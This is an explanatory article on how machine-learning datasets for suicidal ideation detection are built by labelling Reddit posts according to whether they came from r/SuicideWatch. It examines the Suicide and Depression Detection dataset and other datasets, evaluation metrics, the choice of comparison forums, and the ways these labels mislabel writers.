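# Forum membership as a label for suicidal ideation: how automatically labelled Reddit datasets are built, checked and used

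## Suicidal ideation, Reddit forums and automatic labels

Suicidal ideation means thinking about or wishing for one's own death by suicide. For about a decade, computer scientists have been building programs that try to detect it in online writing, in the hope that help can arrive before an attempt. *Suicidal Ideation Detection*, a survey of the field by Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019), describes the task as using data about a person, or text the person wrote, to decide whether they have suicidal thoughts. Such a program learns from examples labelled as suicidal or non-suicidal. Many studies use forum labels, which they assign without anyone reading the texts. They mark all the posts they take from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum on the website Reddit, as suicidal, and all the posts they take from other Reddit forums as non-suicidal.

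### Ideation, plans, attempts and risk

Clinicians distinguish between suicidal ideation, plans and attempts, which people lump together in everyday speech. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo, 2022) divides ideation into a passive form, in which a person thinks about suicide and wishes to be dead, and an active form, in which the person intends and plans an attempt. Passive ideation can quickly become active when circumstances worsen. A plan adds decisions about how or when. *Suicide*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), defines an attempt as potentially injurious behaviour toward oneself with intent to die, whether or not any injury follows.

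Definitions differ on whether suicidal ideation includes planning. NIMH counts planning as part of ideation. IYI's *Suicidal Ideation*, a short research summary, notes that no definition is generally accepted and that some researchers treat planning as a separate stage. Survey figures give a good reason to separate them, because most American adults who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025 made no plan. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency behind the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, estimates that 13.9 million adults had such thoughts that year, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million made an attempt. In the 2024 figures that NIMH reproduces, 424,000 of the 2.2 million adults who attempted suicide had made no plan, so not everyone passes through the stages in order.

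The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts thoughts of self-harm without intent to die in a separate category and mentions motives such as regulating a bad mood or seeking help. The CDC definitions that the Indian Health Service reproduces also include a class of self-injury with undetermined intent, because intent can be hard to establish even with a patient in the room. A stranger reading a few paragraphs on a forum has less information for judging intent.

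Finally, suicidal ideation differs from suicide risk, which concerns the future. Ideation is a warning sign for suicide, but McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) write in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* that its predictive properties as a test of later suicide are unclear. One possible reason is that far more people think about suicide than die by it. In the United States, 14.3 million adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, while about 49,300 people of all ages died by suicide in 2023. People who don't disclose suicidal thoughts may also be at risk. Yeskuatov and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which nearly 80% of people outside psychiatric care who died by suicide had not disclosed such thoughts when asked beforehand. A dataset of risk ratings and a dataset of ideation labels can therefore look interchangeable to a programmer, even though the ratings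 are forecasts about a person and the labels describe that person's present state of mind.

### Reddit and r/SuicideWatch

Reddit consists of many thousands of topic forums, called subreddits and written r/name. Users write posts, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. Volunteer moderators run each forum and remove content that breaks its rules. Posts can be up to 40,000 characters long, which leaves room for a long account of someone's situation. Twitter's limit was 280 characters when Yeskuatov and colleagues compared the two.

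Opening a Reddit account takes a username and a password, and an e-mail address is optional. Accounts are therefore pseudonymous: a reader can link an account's posts to each other, but not to a legal name. Because a new account is free, some people open one for a single painful post and then abandon it, which Reddit users call a throwaway. This protects the writer but makes the data harder for researchers to interpret, since one person with two accounts looks like two people and the throwaway has almost no history. Filters make this worse. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, kept only users with at least ten posts across Reddit, which excludes every single-use account.

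r/SuicideWatch opened on 16 December 2008. By February 2025 it had more than 516,000 members and eight active moderators, according to Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*. Its rules forbid trolling, guilt-tripping, "tough love" and any encouragement of suicide, and they advise against recommending particular therapies or medications.

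According to its stated purpose, as quoted by Shing and colleagues, r/SuicideWatch offers peer support to people struggling with suicidal thoughts and to anyone "worried about someone who may be at risk". Only the first group is describing their own ideation. Research descriptions sometimes omit the second group. Shimgekar and colleagues, for example, quote only the half about suicidal thoughts. Posts by worried people still appear in the data. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning datasets, the preview of one two-class collection includes a post by someone frightened that their partner may die by suicide, and the post is labelled "suicide".

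On Reddit, a member is a subscriber, someone who has asked to see a forum's posts, but research on forum labels almost always uses "member" to mean a person who has posted there. The two populations differ greatly in size. Shimgekar and colleagues found 36,879 people who wrote a post between May 2023 and February 2024, compared with those 516,000 subscribers. Another 22,529 commented without posting. Commenters may be in crisis or may be comforting someone who is, so a dataset that counted them as members would include a rather different group of people. Some studies also treat the first post as an event in a person's life. *Time-to-event modeling of subreddits transitions to r/SuicideWatch* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2023), for instance, models the time until a Reddit user posts in the forum to study how ideation develops.

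### How a program learns from labels

In supervised text classification, a program receives labelled texts and adjusts its internal settings until it can predict the label from the text. The texts it learns from form the training set. Researchers hold back the rest as a test set, give the program those texts without their labels, and count how often it predicts the label correctly. *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which fifteen teams predicted suicide risk from Reddit posts. It used the common 80-20 split, with 993 users for training and 249 for testing. A label can describe either a post or a user. Of the 26 Reddit studies that Yeskuatov and colleagues reviewed, 8 made predictions about posts and 18 about users.

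The test shows whether what the program has learned carries over to texts it has never seen, but not whether the labels were right. Training and test labels usually come from the same procedure, so if that procedure makes systematic errors and the program learns to repeat them, the test counts them as correct. Ji and colleagues also raise the concern that models sometimes learn statistical clues in the wording and miss what the person intends.

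### Why researchers turned to the forum

Better labels exist but are hard to collect in large numbers. US health records fall under a strict privacy law, and shared medical datasets are tiny by the field's standards. Shing and colleagues contrast a 2017 competition that used 400 clinical notes and pathology reports with a widely used collection of 1.2 million company e-mails. Some researchers have asked people to donate their private social media data, but Zirikly and colleagues say this takes considerable effort and the results are difficult to share with other teams. Questionnaires and structured interviews such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale need time and trained staff, and rely on people reporting their own thoughts. Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation*, note that stigma and fear of involuntary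 hospitalization lead some people to withhold those thoughts.

People can be paid or persuaded to read the posts instead, but in Shing and colleagues' project they rated far fewer users than an automatic rule could label. Four volunteer experts rated 245 users. Crowd workers, recruited online and paid by the task, were supposed to rate 1,097, but participation fell and they rated only 934. The rule "has posted in r/SuicideWatch", even combined with a minimum of ten posts across Reddit, yielded 11,129 users from the same archive, who had written 1,556,194 posts. Reading the posts can also be distressing. CNN (2016), reporting on a BBC interview with a moderator of the forum, mentioned the emotional consequences for the volunteers involved, and an annotator who reads hundreds of such posts is exposed to much the same material.

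A weak label avoids these difficulties by using an inexpensive, rule-based substitute for a human or clinical judgment, and a forum label is one kind. Some weak labels are very loose. To get a first rough signal of self-hate, Shimgekar and colleagues trained a classifier on comments that other researchers had rated for hate speech, while acknowledging that the two are not directly linked. Other weak labels are checked by hand. Shing and colleagues modelled their data collection on earlier work by Coppersmith and others, who searched Twitter for people stating that they had received a diagnosis and then went through the matches to remove jokes. A pure forum label has no such manual check. In one experiment, Shing and colleagues used this kind of label themselves, counting everyone in their rated sample who had posted in r/SuicideWatch as a positive case regardless of the risk rating, and they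 acknowledged that the definition was noisy.

Researchers also had positive reasons to trust this forum. *Automatic extraction of informal topics from online suicidal ideation*, which analysed posts from 2008 to 2016, called it "remarkably clean" because few people post harassing or off-topic remarks there and moderators quickly remove those that appear. *Social Behavior and Mental Health* (2021) said that mental health subreddits gather in one place a high percentage of "ground-truth data", meaning data whose correct answers are known. The claim that the forum is clean is plausible, but it doesn't show that every author has suicidal thoughts. Moderators have no reason to remove a worried parent's post, for example, because it is on topic.

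### Reading a score

Papers in this field report results using a few standard measures, which a small invented example can define. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 200 are labelled "suicidal". The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows how a classifier sorts them.

| | Classifier: suicidal | Classifier: non-suicidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: suicidal | 160 | 40 | 200 |
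| Label: non-suicidal | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of posts on which the classifier and the label agree, in this case 880 of 1,000, or 88%. It can make a poor classifier look good. A program that classified every post here as non-suicidal would reach 80% accuracy while missing every post labelled suicidal.

Precision is the share of the classifier's alarms that the labels confirm, 160 of 240, or 0.67. Recall is the share of labelled positives that the classifier finds, 160 of 200, or 0.80. The two pull against each other, because a program that raises more alarms tends to catch more positives and to be wrong more often. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

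F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Some papers instead report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for each class. In this example, the non-suicidal class has an F1 of 0.92, and macro F1 is 0.83.

AUC can't be calculated from the table alone. Most classifiers give each post a score and flag posts that score above some threshold, and the table records the outcome at only one threshold. AUC measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives. It is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting half. The 200 positives and 800 negatives make 160,000 pairs, so if the count is 144,000, the AUC is 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

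Kappa measures agreement after allowing for luck, and researchers use it mostly to compare two human annotators. In the example, the labels mark 20% of posts as suicidal and the classifier marks 24%. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 65.6% of posts. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond that level, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

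kappa = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

Full agreement gives 1, and the program that never raises an alarm gets 0 despite its 80% accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and can be used with more than two annotators and with missing ratings. Shing and colleagues take 0.8 as the conventional threshold for reliable agreement.

All of these measures are calculated as if the labels were correct, so they can't reveal labelling errors. Suppose that 30 of the 200 posts labelled suicidal came from people worried about a friend or relative, and that the classifier flagged all 30. The table counts them as successes. If someone corrected those labels, precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.54 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.63, even though the classifier's output would be the same.

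Published classifiers often score far higher than this invented one. A score of 97% against forum labels shows that a program can tell posts in r/SuicideWatch from the posts the researchers chose for comparison. The program might be recognising suicidal ideation, but it might also be responding to distress of any kind, to suicide as a topic, or to writing habits shared by the forum's regulars. Each of these could produce the same score, so the score alone doesn't show which of them the program has detected.

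## How a forum becomes a label

To build a forum-labelled dataset, a researcher chooses a forum to supply the suicidal posts, chooses other forums for comparison, downloads posts, filters them, labels each one by the forum it came from, balances the two classes, and splits the posts into training and test sets. Each step affects what "suicidal" and "non-suicidal" mean in the finished dataset, although nobody has to read a post.

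### The seven steps

The forum used for positive samples determines whose writing counts as suicidal. Researchers nearly always choose r/SuicideWatch, which Ji and colleagues describe in their survey as a heavily used source. The samples then come from everyone who posts there, including worried relatives and throwaway accounts. *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts* counted 42,723 authors in the forum between December 2008 and August 2015, and 5,882 of them (13.8%) had "throw" in their usernames.

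Researchers have much more choice for the comparison posts, which can come from almost any other forum on Reddit. Some pick casual or cheerful forums and others pick forums about depression or anxiety, which makes the task very different.

The download determines the period the data cover. Many dataset builders used Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit posts. Mafi and Alam (2023), in *Suicidal Ideation Detection Reddit Dataset*, used a program that queries Reddit directly, and Shimgekar and colleagues used another service, PullPush. If the posts labelled suicidal come from one year and the comparison posts from another, a classifier can tell them apart by their references to the news.

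Researchers then filter the posts. *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts* describes a fairly typical set of filters. The researchers dropped posts that users or moderators had deleted, as well as posts by the moderators and their automated assistant. They also dropped very short posts and posts of more than 1,500 words, because their annotators struggled with both. When a project has no annotators, a length filter still removes one-line pleas for help, and nobody notices. Some teams also edit the text. In *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025), a competition entry on detecting depression, the researchers deleted mentions of the two forums they had used, so that a model would have to rely on the rest of the post.

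Labelling posts by forum then takes a single instruction to the computer. The SINAI team gave every post from r/depression a 1 and every post from r/AdviceForTeens a 0, assuming that posts from the second forum were less indicative of depression. *Advancing Mental Disorder Detection* (2025) calls it "reasonable to assume" that posts from mental health forums reflect some form of mental disturbance. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (Hasan and Saquer, 2024) argues that people who post on r/SuicideWatch can be expected to "have experienced suicidal intent in their lives". That may well be true of most of them, but the label describes a single post, and someone who has experienced suicidal intent at some point may not express it in that post.

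The same rule can label people. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) treats a user's first post in r/SuicideWatch as the moment of disclosure and tries to predict that post from the user's earlier writing elsewhere.

Balancing gives both classes the same number of posts. This makes accuracy less misleading, but it also makes r/SuicideWatch posts far more common in the dataset than on Reddit. They make up half of a balanced dataset, but only about one in 1,800 of the Reddit posts in the Pushshift archive for April 2019 (10,037 of roughly 18.3 million).

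The final step, splitting the posts into training and test sets, affects how far anyone can trust the test results. Ding, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *A novel multi-model feature generation technique for suicide detection*, used the usual 80-20 split of posts. This can put posts by the same person in both sets, and the program may then recognise that person's spelling and punctuation. Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, estimate that someone with ten or more posts would almost certainly appear in both sets, so they split their data by user instead. This is only possible if the dataset records who wrote each post.

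### The Suicide and Depression Detection dataset

The Suicide and Depression Detection dataset (SDD) is a large and popular product of this procedure. Its creator, Komati, put it on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site. Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection* reproduces the accompanying description, in which Komati explains wanting to build a classifier for suicidal ideation and that no public dataset seemed to exist.

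Komati used Pushshift to collect posts made on r/SuicideWatch between 16 December 2008, the day the forum opened, and 2 January 2021, and labelled them all "suicide". The "non-suicide" posts come from r/teenagers, a general forum for adolescents, but the description gives no dates for them. An earlier release, version 13, had a third class of posts from r/depression, starting on 1 January 2009. The current release has only the "suicide" and "non-suicide" classes, with 232,074 posts split equally between them. Posts labelled "suicide" average 202 words, compared with 61 for those labelled "non-suicide".

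According to the description, the collection included every post to r/SuicideWatch in those twelve years. Komati's released file can't contain them all. *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts* had found 90,518 by August 2015, and Zheng, Tao and Zhou (2025), in *RSD-15K*, drew on an archive with 139,455 more from 2020 and 2021 alone. At the rate of April 2019, the forum would produce 116,037 posts in less than a year. The description gives no rule for which posts were kept, so users of the dataset can't tell whether the selection favoured certain years or kinds of post.

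Ding and colleagues print four rows of the file. The two labelled "non-suicide" are a remark about enjoying compliments from strangers and a complaint about people complaining about 2020. Komati's rule gives the same "suicide" label to a short, desperate request for help that doesn't mention suicide and to a post that begins with the writer describing a former wife's threats to kill herself. The printed text of the second post breaks off before the writer's own state of mind becomes clear.

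### Variants of the design

A group led by Shaoxiong Ji, the survey's first author, had released a smaller collection in 2018 with 3,549 posts from r/SuicideWatch. Zheng and colleagues list its Reddit part at 7,098 posts, exactly twice that number, and say that both it and SDD take their labels from the community where each post appeared. Later dataset builders kept using r/SuicideWatch but changed the posts they compared it with.

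| Dataset | Comparison forums | Posts in total |
|---|---|---|
| SDD, two-class version | r/teenagers | 232,074 |
| Hasan and Saquer | r/socialanxiety, r/TrueOffMyChest, r/bipolar, r/confidence, r/geopolitics | 37,821 |
| Mafi and Alam | casual or cheerful forums, among them r/CasualConversation and r/CongratsLikeImFive | 15,477 |
| SWMH | r/depression, r/Anxiety, r/offmychest, r/bipolar | 54,412 |

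Hasan and Saquer took 18,566 posts from r/SuicideWatch from October to December 2022, and 19,255 from the five other forums. They describe those other forums as having nothing to do with suicide, which is a safe assumption for r/geopolitics but much less safe for r/bipolar, or for r/TrueOffMyChest, where people confess things they can't tell anyone they know.

The dataset in the last row, unlike the others, uses the forum names themselves as classes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced it, as the SuicideWatch and Mental Health Collection (SWMH), in *Suicidal Ideation and Mental Disorder Detection with Attentive Relation Networks*. Its posts come from five forums, with 10,182 from r/SuicideWatch and 18,746 from r/depression, the largest class. No class is called "non-suicidal", and the labels are accurate as forum names. They become misleading when someone reads "SuicideWatch" as "has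 suicidal ideation", as the paper's title encourages. Ji, Li and colleagues also note that people in these forums discuss their relatives' disorders as well as their own.

The Robin dataset addresses a weakness in most of these datasets. If the word "suicide" hardly ever appears in the comparison posts, a program can do well by looking for it. Robin therefore also includes comparison posts that mention suicide, some written by people bereaved by it and others that are flippant remarks. People checked a sample of the labels. A model trained on Robin has to separate different ways of talking about suicide, which is closer to the problem a moderator faces. The labels are still imperfect, because a bereaved person can also have suicidal thoughts.

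### How the comparison forums set the difficulty

A short calculation shows why the comparison forums matter so much. A program that learns from forum labels estimates the odds that a post came from r/SuicideWatch and not from the comparison forums. By Bayes' rule,

odds given the text = [P(text | r/SuicideWatch) / P(text | comparison forums)] × [share of r/SuicideWatch posts / share of comparison posts]

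P(text | r/SuicideWatch) is the probability that a post in that forum contains the text. In a balanced dataset the last bracket equals 1, so the result depends only on the first. The builder's choice of comparison posts determines the first bracket's denominator but doesn't affect its numerator.

Suppose that 10% of posts in r/SuicideWatch mention hopelessness, compared with 8% in r/depression and 0.5% in r/teenagers. (These numbers are invented.) In a dataset that uses r/teenagers for comparison, a mention of hopelessness is strong evidence for the suicidal label, because it multiplies the odds that the post came from r/SuicideWatch by 20. If the dataset uses r/depression instead, the same mention is almost useless, because it multiplies those odds by only 1.25.

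*A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) compares the vocabulary of six mental health forums with that of general forums on subjects such as politics, sport and bicycle touring. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two collections use each word equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. The mental health forums differed from the general ones by about 0.41 on average, but from each other by only 0.18 to 0.23. r/SuicideWatch wasn't among the six, but its vocabulary is probably also closer to that of a depression forum than to that of a bicycle touring forum.

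Scores follow this pattern, although the evidence is imperfect. On SWMH, where all five forums involve distress or confession, the best model from Ji, Li and their co-authors reached 64.7% accuracy. Always answering "depression" would have given 34.7%. Hasan and Saquer reached 93.2% with their mixture of related and unrelated forums, and models trained on SDD have exceeded 95%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because SWMH has five classes instead of two and its 64.7% came from an older type of model. A controlled test would keep the model and the r/SuicideWatch posts fixed and change only the comparison forum.

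Including a related forum in the comparison doesn't guarantee a hard task, either. In the same benchmark, Hasan and Saquer report an F1 of about 98% for telling r/bipolar posts from a mixture that included r/depression. But they had selected r/bipolar posts in which the writer openly declared having the disorder, which makes those posts easy to recognise.

The link between a post's length and its label differs between datasets. In SDD the suicidal posts are more than three times as long as the others, but in Hasan and Saquer's set they are shorter, averaging 851 characters against 1,053. A program that had learned from SDD to treat length as a warning sign would count it as evidence for the wrong label in the second set.

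Unless people read and label the posts, builders therefore face a trade-off. If they choose remote forums for comparison, few of the posts there will express suicidal ideation, so most negative labels will be right, but a program can succeed by detecting only the topic or general mood. Closer forums, such as r/depression, require finer distinctions, but more of the posts labelled non-suicidal will come from people who are thinking about suicide. SDCNL, a set of 1,895 posts, uses r/depression as its only comparison, and *Beyond Semantics* (2026) presents its two classes simply as "suicide" and "non-suicide".

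### Keywords and self-reported diagnoses

Two other low-effort methods produce different errors. In keyword selection, researchers search for posts that contain words such as "suicidal". Baydili, Tasci and Tasci (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Depression and Suicidal Tendencies in Social Media Data*, describe a set of 1,298 tweets that all mention suicide, of which 514 (about 40%) are labelled non-suicidal. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) started from posts that adolescents had tagged with suicide-related terms. Two annotators read the posts and found 138 that used the language of suicide but showed neither ideation nor suicidal behaviour.

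Keyword searches also miss people who never use the keywords. A search for "suicide" would miss the desperate request for help in SDD, for example. The forum rule includes that post, although its writer may not have had suicidal thoughts. This advantage of forum labels explains why Robin's builders emphasised that they had not used keywords to generate their data.

Coppersmith and others introduced the search for self-reported diagnoses on Twitter in 2014, and researchers have since used it on Reddit. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) describes SMHD, a Reddit dataset built this way. Its builders matched users who reported a diagnosis with others who posted about as much but never about mental health. They then removed the diagnosed users' posts in mental health forums, and any others that contained mental health language.

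That last step is the most important difference from a forum label. In SMHD, the label comes from one piece of writing, and the program has to predict it from other writing by the same person. With a post-level forum label, the program classifies the same post that was labelled, so it can use any clue that the post came from r/SuicideWatch.

*Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) points out that self-report also biases the sample, because some groups are more open about their conditions than others. The search patterns used to find self-reports are loose as well. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) found 12,724 posts by active users that combined a first-person phrase with a mental health term, but only 4,679 remained when the writer had to claim the condition explicitly. By this stricter standard, the first rule was wrong for most of the posts it matched.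 The method also does not transfer easily to suicidal ideation, which is a changing state of mind and not a diagnosis that someone receives once and reports later.

### What happens to the labels after release

Once a dataset is public, its users write their own descriptions of it, and readers often see those instead of the original. Some descriptions of SDD differ greatly from the original. Aldhyani, Alsubari and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Analyzing Suicidal Ideation on Social Media*, describe all 232,074 posts as coming from r/SuicideWatch, half of them suicidal and half not. A reader who saw only this account would assume that a person had read the forum's posts and sorted them, which would make high accuracy far more impressive. Ding and colleagues name r/SuicideWatch and r/depression as the sources and leave out r/teenagers. Their readers would reasonably conclude that the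 model had learned to tell suicidal posts from depressed ones. The original description makes that mistake easy, because its title and opening line still include "depression" although the two-class version has no depression class. Baydili and colleagues and *AI-driven early diagnosis of specific mental disorders* are among the papers that describe the dataset correctly.

Descriptions of the file's contents also conflict. Zheng and colleagues report 236,258 posts and no information about users. Ding and colleagues list columns for a number, the text and the class. Karthiga and colleagues, however, report 78,541 distinct users and say they grouped the posts by a user identifier in the source dataset. They also start from 233,337 posts, with 116,635 in the smaller class, and say that 116,037 was the largest number per class that balancing allowed, although by their own figures it would have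 been 116,635. These accounts don't fit a single file, and the discrepancy matters because nobody could have divided the data by user without user identifiers.

Some uploads copy, or appear to copy, earlier datasets. *Suicide Reddit Dataset* (Basyouni, 2023) contains 3,549 posts from r/SuicideWatch and 3,652 from popular forums. It has the same number of suicidal posts as the 2018 collection by Ji's group, but it appears under a different contributor's name and refers to "our dataset". Another user reissued 200,000 posts from version 13 of SDD on Hugging Face under the tag "depression", but states that the data came from Kaggle.

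Hasan and Saquer published a dataset of 37,821 posts in 2024 and included it in their benchmark in April 2026, but they described its labels differently each time. The data is clearly the same, since they present the benchmark as a consolidation of four datasets from their earlier work, and the average post lengths agree to three decimal places.

| | 2024 paper | April 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
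| Authors | Khalid Hasan and Jamil Saquer | Khalid Hasan and Jamil Saquer |
| Posts and period | 37,821, October to December 2022 | 37,821, October to December 2022 |
| Source of the labels | All r/SuicideWatch posts marked suicidal, all others non-suicidal | Authors collected the posts and then "proceeded to annotate" them; no forum rule given |
| Human reading | Random sample of 756 posts | Random sample of 756 posts, followed by a statement that two coders annotated "all posts" |
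| Kappa | 0.897 for Author 1 and 0.854 for Author 2 | 0.897 and 0.854, described as agreement between annotators |

The statement that two coders annotated "all posts" directly follows the sentence about the sample, so it probably means all 756, though a hurried reader could easily take it to mean all 37,821. The clearer discrepancy is that the benchmark's section on suicidal ideation omits the forum rule, which the 2024 paper states outright. For another of the four datasets, which covers several disorders, the benchmark does explain that a post's forum determined its class.

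The two publications also describe the kappa values differently. The 2024 paper gives a separate value for each author, although two coders who label the same posts produce only one kappa between them. Separate values would make sense if each author's labels were compared with the forum labels, but the paper doesn't specify the comparison. The benchmark reports the same two numbers as agreement between the annotators, and neither publication explains the change. The dataset's labels are best treated as forum labels with a human check on 2% of them.

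### From suicide label to depression label

Karthiga and colleagues went further and changed what the label stands for. In a paper published in August 2026, they trained a model of depression risk on SDD after renaming "suicide" as "at-risk" and "non-suicide" as "control". They acknowledge that suicidality and depression are clinically distinct, but defend the change at some length.

Their defence has three parts. Suicidal ideation is one of the criteria for major depressive disorder in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, so they regard posts that express it as signs of severe depression. The posts also contain language that earlier studies associate with depression, such as absolute words like "never" and frequent references to oneself. Finally, they offer the model's score as a prompt for clinical assessment, not as a diagnosis.

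They are right that the manual lists suicidal thoughts as a criterion for depression, but it is one of nine, and a person can meet the definition without it. People can also have suicidal thoughts without being depressed. A perfect label for ideation would therefore miss many depressed people and include some who aren't depressed. The argument from language is stronger because it concerns the posts themselves, but hopeless and self-focused writing would set r/SuicideWatch apart from r/teenagers whether or not the writers had a depressive disorder. Presenting the output as a screening score makes errors less harmful but doesn't change what the score measures.

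The defence also assumes that the original label records suicidal ideation. Karthiga and colleagues write that SDD's labels reflect both the community and the presence of explicit suicidal language, but Komati's description mentions only the community. The defence also does little to support the labels of the control group, which consists of posts from r/teenagers that nobody screened for depression. For an outside test, Karthiga and colleagues used posts from r/depression, r/anxiety and r/mentalhealth, with labels based on community membership and self-reported conditions, again without a clinician's judgment.

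### How common forum labels are

It is hard to tell how many current studies rely on forum labels. *Suicidal Ideation Detection on Social Media* (2022), a review of machine-learning methods, counted annotation schemes and found that most studies labelled their data by hand, but that count is now four years old. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) reviewed mental health datasets more recently in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, but they excluded social media, so their review can't update the count. Their pool fell from 543 papers to 259 when they removed those whose titles or abstracts mentioned social media, which suggests how much of the field depends on such data. The 45 datasets they finally examined came mostly from clinics and were usually labelled by hand.

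Some researchers, including Karthiga and colleagues, still use forum labels. Others now use r/SuicideWatch only to find posts or people and leave the labelling to human readers. An early example was the University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset*, produced by Shing and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with a background in psychology label 14,613 posts from the forum, and their scheme includes a category for posts that show no suicidal risk or concern someone else. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) describes a competition in which trained annotators labelled 1,635 posts by 153 users. SDD, which anyone with a Kaggle account can download, is about 140 times as large as that competition's labelled set.

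## What posting in r/SuicideWatch does and does not show

When dataset builders label a post by its forum, they infer the writer's state of mind from where that person chose to post. *Disordering Datasets* (Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas, 2022), a critical study of mental health datasets, identifies the underlying assumption that people who post in r/SuicideWatch are disclosing some personal experience of suicidal ideation. *Robin* (2022) made the stronger assumption that every post in r/SuicideWatch was suicidal and that every post from the other forums it used was not.

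A post in r/SuicideWatch is evidence of its author's suicidal ideation if it is about the author, describes their present state, concerns suicide and not just distress, and is sincere. Even if each condition rarely fails, a noticeable share of posts can fail at least one. For example, if each failed in 5% of posts (an invented figure), all four would hold in between 80% and 95% of posts, depending on how often the failures coincided. The label may still be correct when a condition fails, because someone who writes about a suicidal friend may have suicidal thoughts too, even though the post gives no evidence of them.

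### From the forum to the author

The most obvious exceptions are posts about somebody else. Some people ask how to help a friend who has talked about dying. Others write after losing someone to suicide, or ask what suicidal people find helpful to hear. Some posts are off-topic, and *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts* gives the example of someone sharing information about a support service.

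*Comparing Suicide Risk Insights derived from Clinical and Social Media data* (2020) lists five labels that psychiatrists used for the forum's users: Supportive, Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. Only the last three come from the Columbia scale. "Supportive" covers people who are there to help, and "Indicator" covers people who show signs of risk without expressing ideation. The forum rule would give all five groups the same label. However, many supporters probably write only comments, which datasets built from posts leave out.

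A post can also describe its author's past thoughts rather than their current ones. Someone might return to the forum to say that they were suicidal two years ago and have recovered, perhaps to encourage others. Human readers don't necessarily correct the error of labelling such a post as current suicidal ideation. The rubric in Hasan and Saquer's benchmark counts any discussion of past attempts as suicidal ideation, which would include many recovery stories. A past attempt matters for judging risk, but it doesn't establish what the person is thinking now.

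*Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality* (2021) compared a method that accounts for time with one that ignores it, using r/SuicideWatch users whom mental health professionals had labelled. The time-aware method was relatively successful at identifying supporters and people with ideation, while the method that ignores time did well on suicidal behaviour and attempts. This makes sense because an attempt remains part of someone's history, whereas ideation comes and goes, and a person who once needed help may return to offer it.

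User-level labels can extend the inference over a longer period. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) gives a positive label to everything that 500 r/SuicideWatch posters had written elsewhere before their first post there, an average of about ten posts each. This label is reasonable for predicting who will later post in the forum, but using it for "implicit" ideation also assumes that the person already had suicidal thoughts when writing each earlier post.

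Some posts in r/SuicideWatch describe distress, such as a break-up, debts or years of loneliness, without mentioning suicide, so readers have to infer whether the writer is suicidal. In the same study, two psychologists reviewed the first r/SuicideWatch posts of 150 users and found explicit disclosures in 84% of them. However, they counted disclosures of self-harm and acute personal crisis as well as suicidal thoughts, and neither self-harm nor a crisis necessarily involves a wish to die.

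Sincerity is probably less of a problem than the other conditions because the forum is moderated, but moderators have only the text to judge by. A forum label also combines three questions that *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* treats separately: whether a post is authentic, whether its author has suicidal ideation, and whether the author might attempt suicide.

### From other forums to the absence of ideation

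The negative label rests on a weaker inference than the positive one. Inferring from a post in r/teenagers that its author has no suicidal thoughts requires assuming that people with such thoughts disclose them, that they do so in r/SuicideWatch, and that they use the same account there.

Many people with suicidal thoughts never tell anyone about them. In the survey behind *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 719 of 14,322 respondents (5%) reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 48% of them had not disclosed those thoughts. A meta-analysis that Shimgekar and colleagues cite puts the disclosure rate at 46.3%. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) found a much higher rate of 75.6% among 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts. Their question covered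 a lifetime, which gives people more time to tell someone, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. Black and Hispanic participants were less likely to have disclosed than white participants. If the same is true online, negative labels will be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

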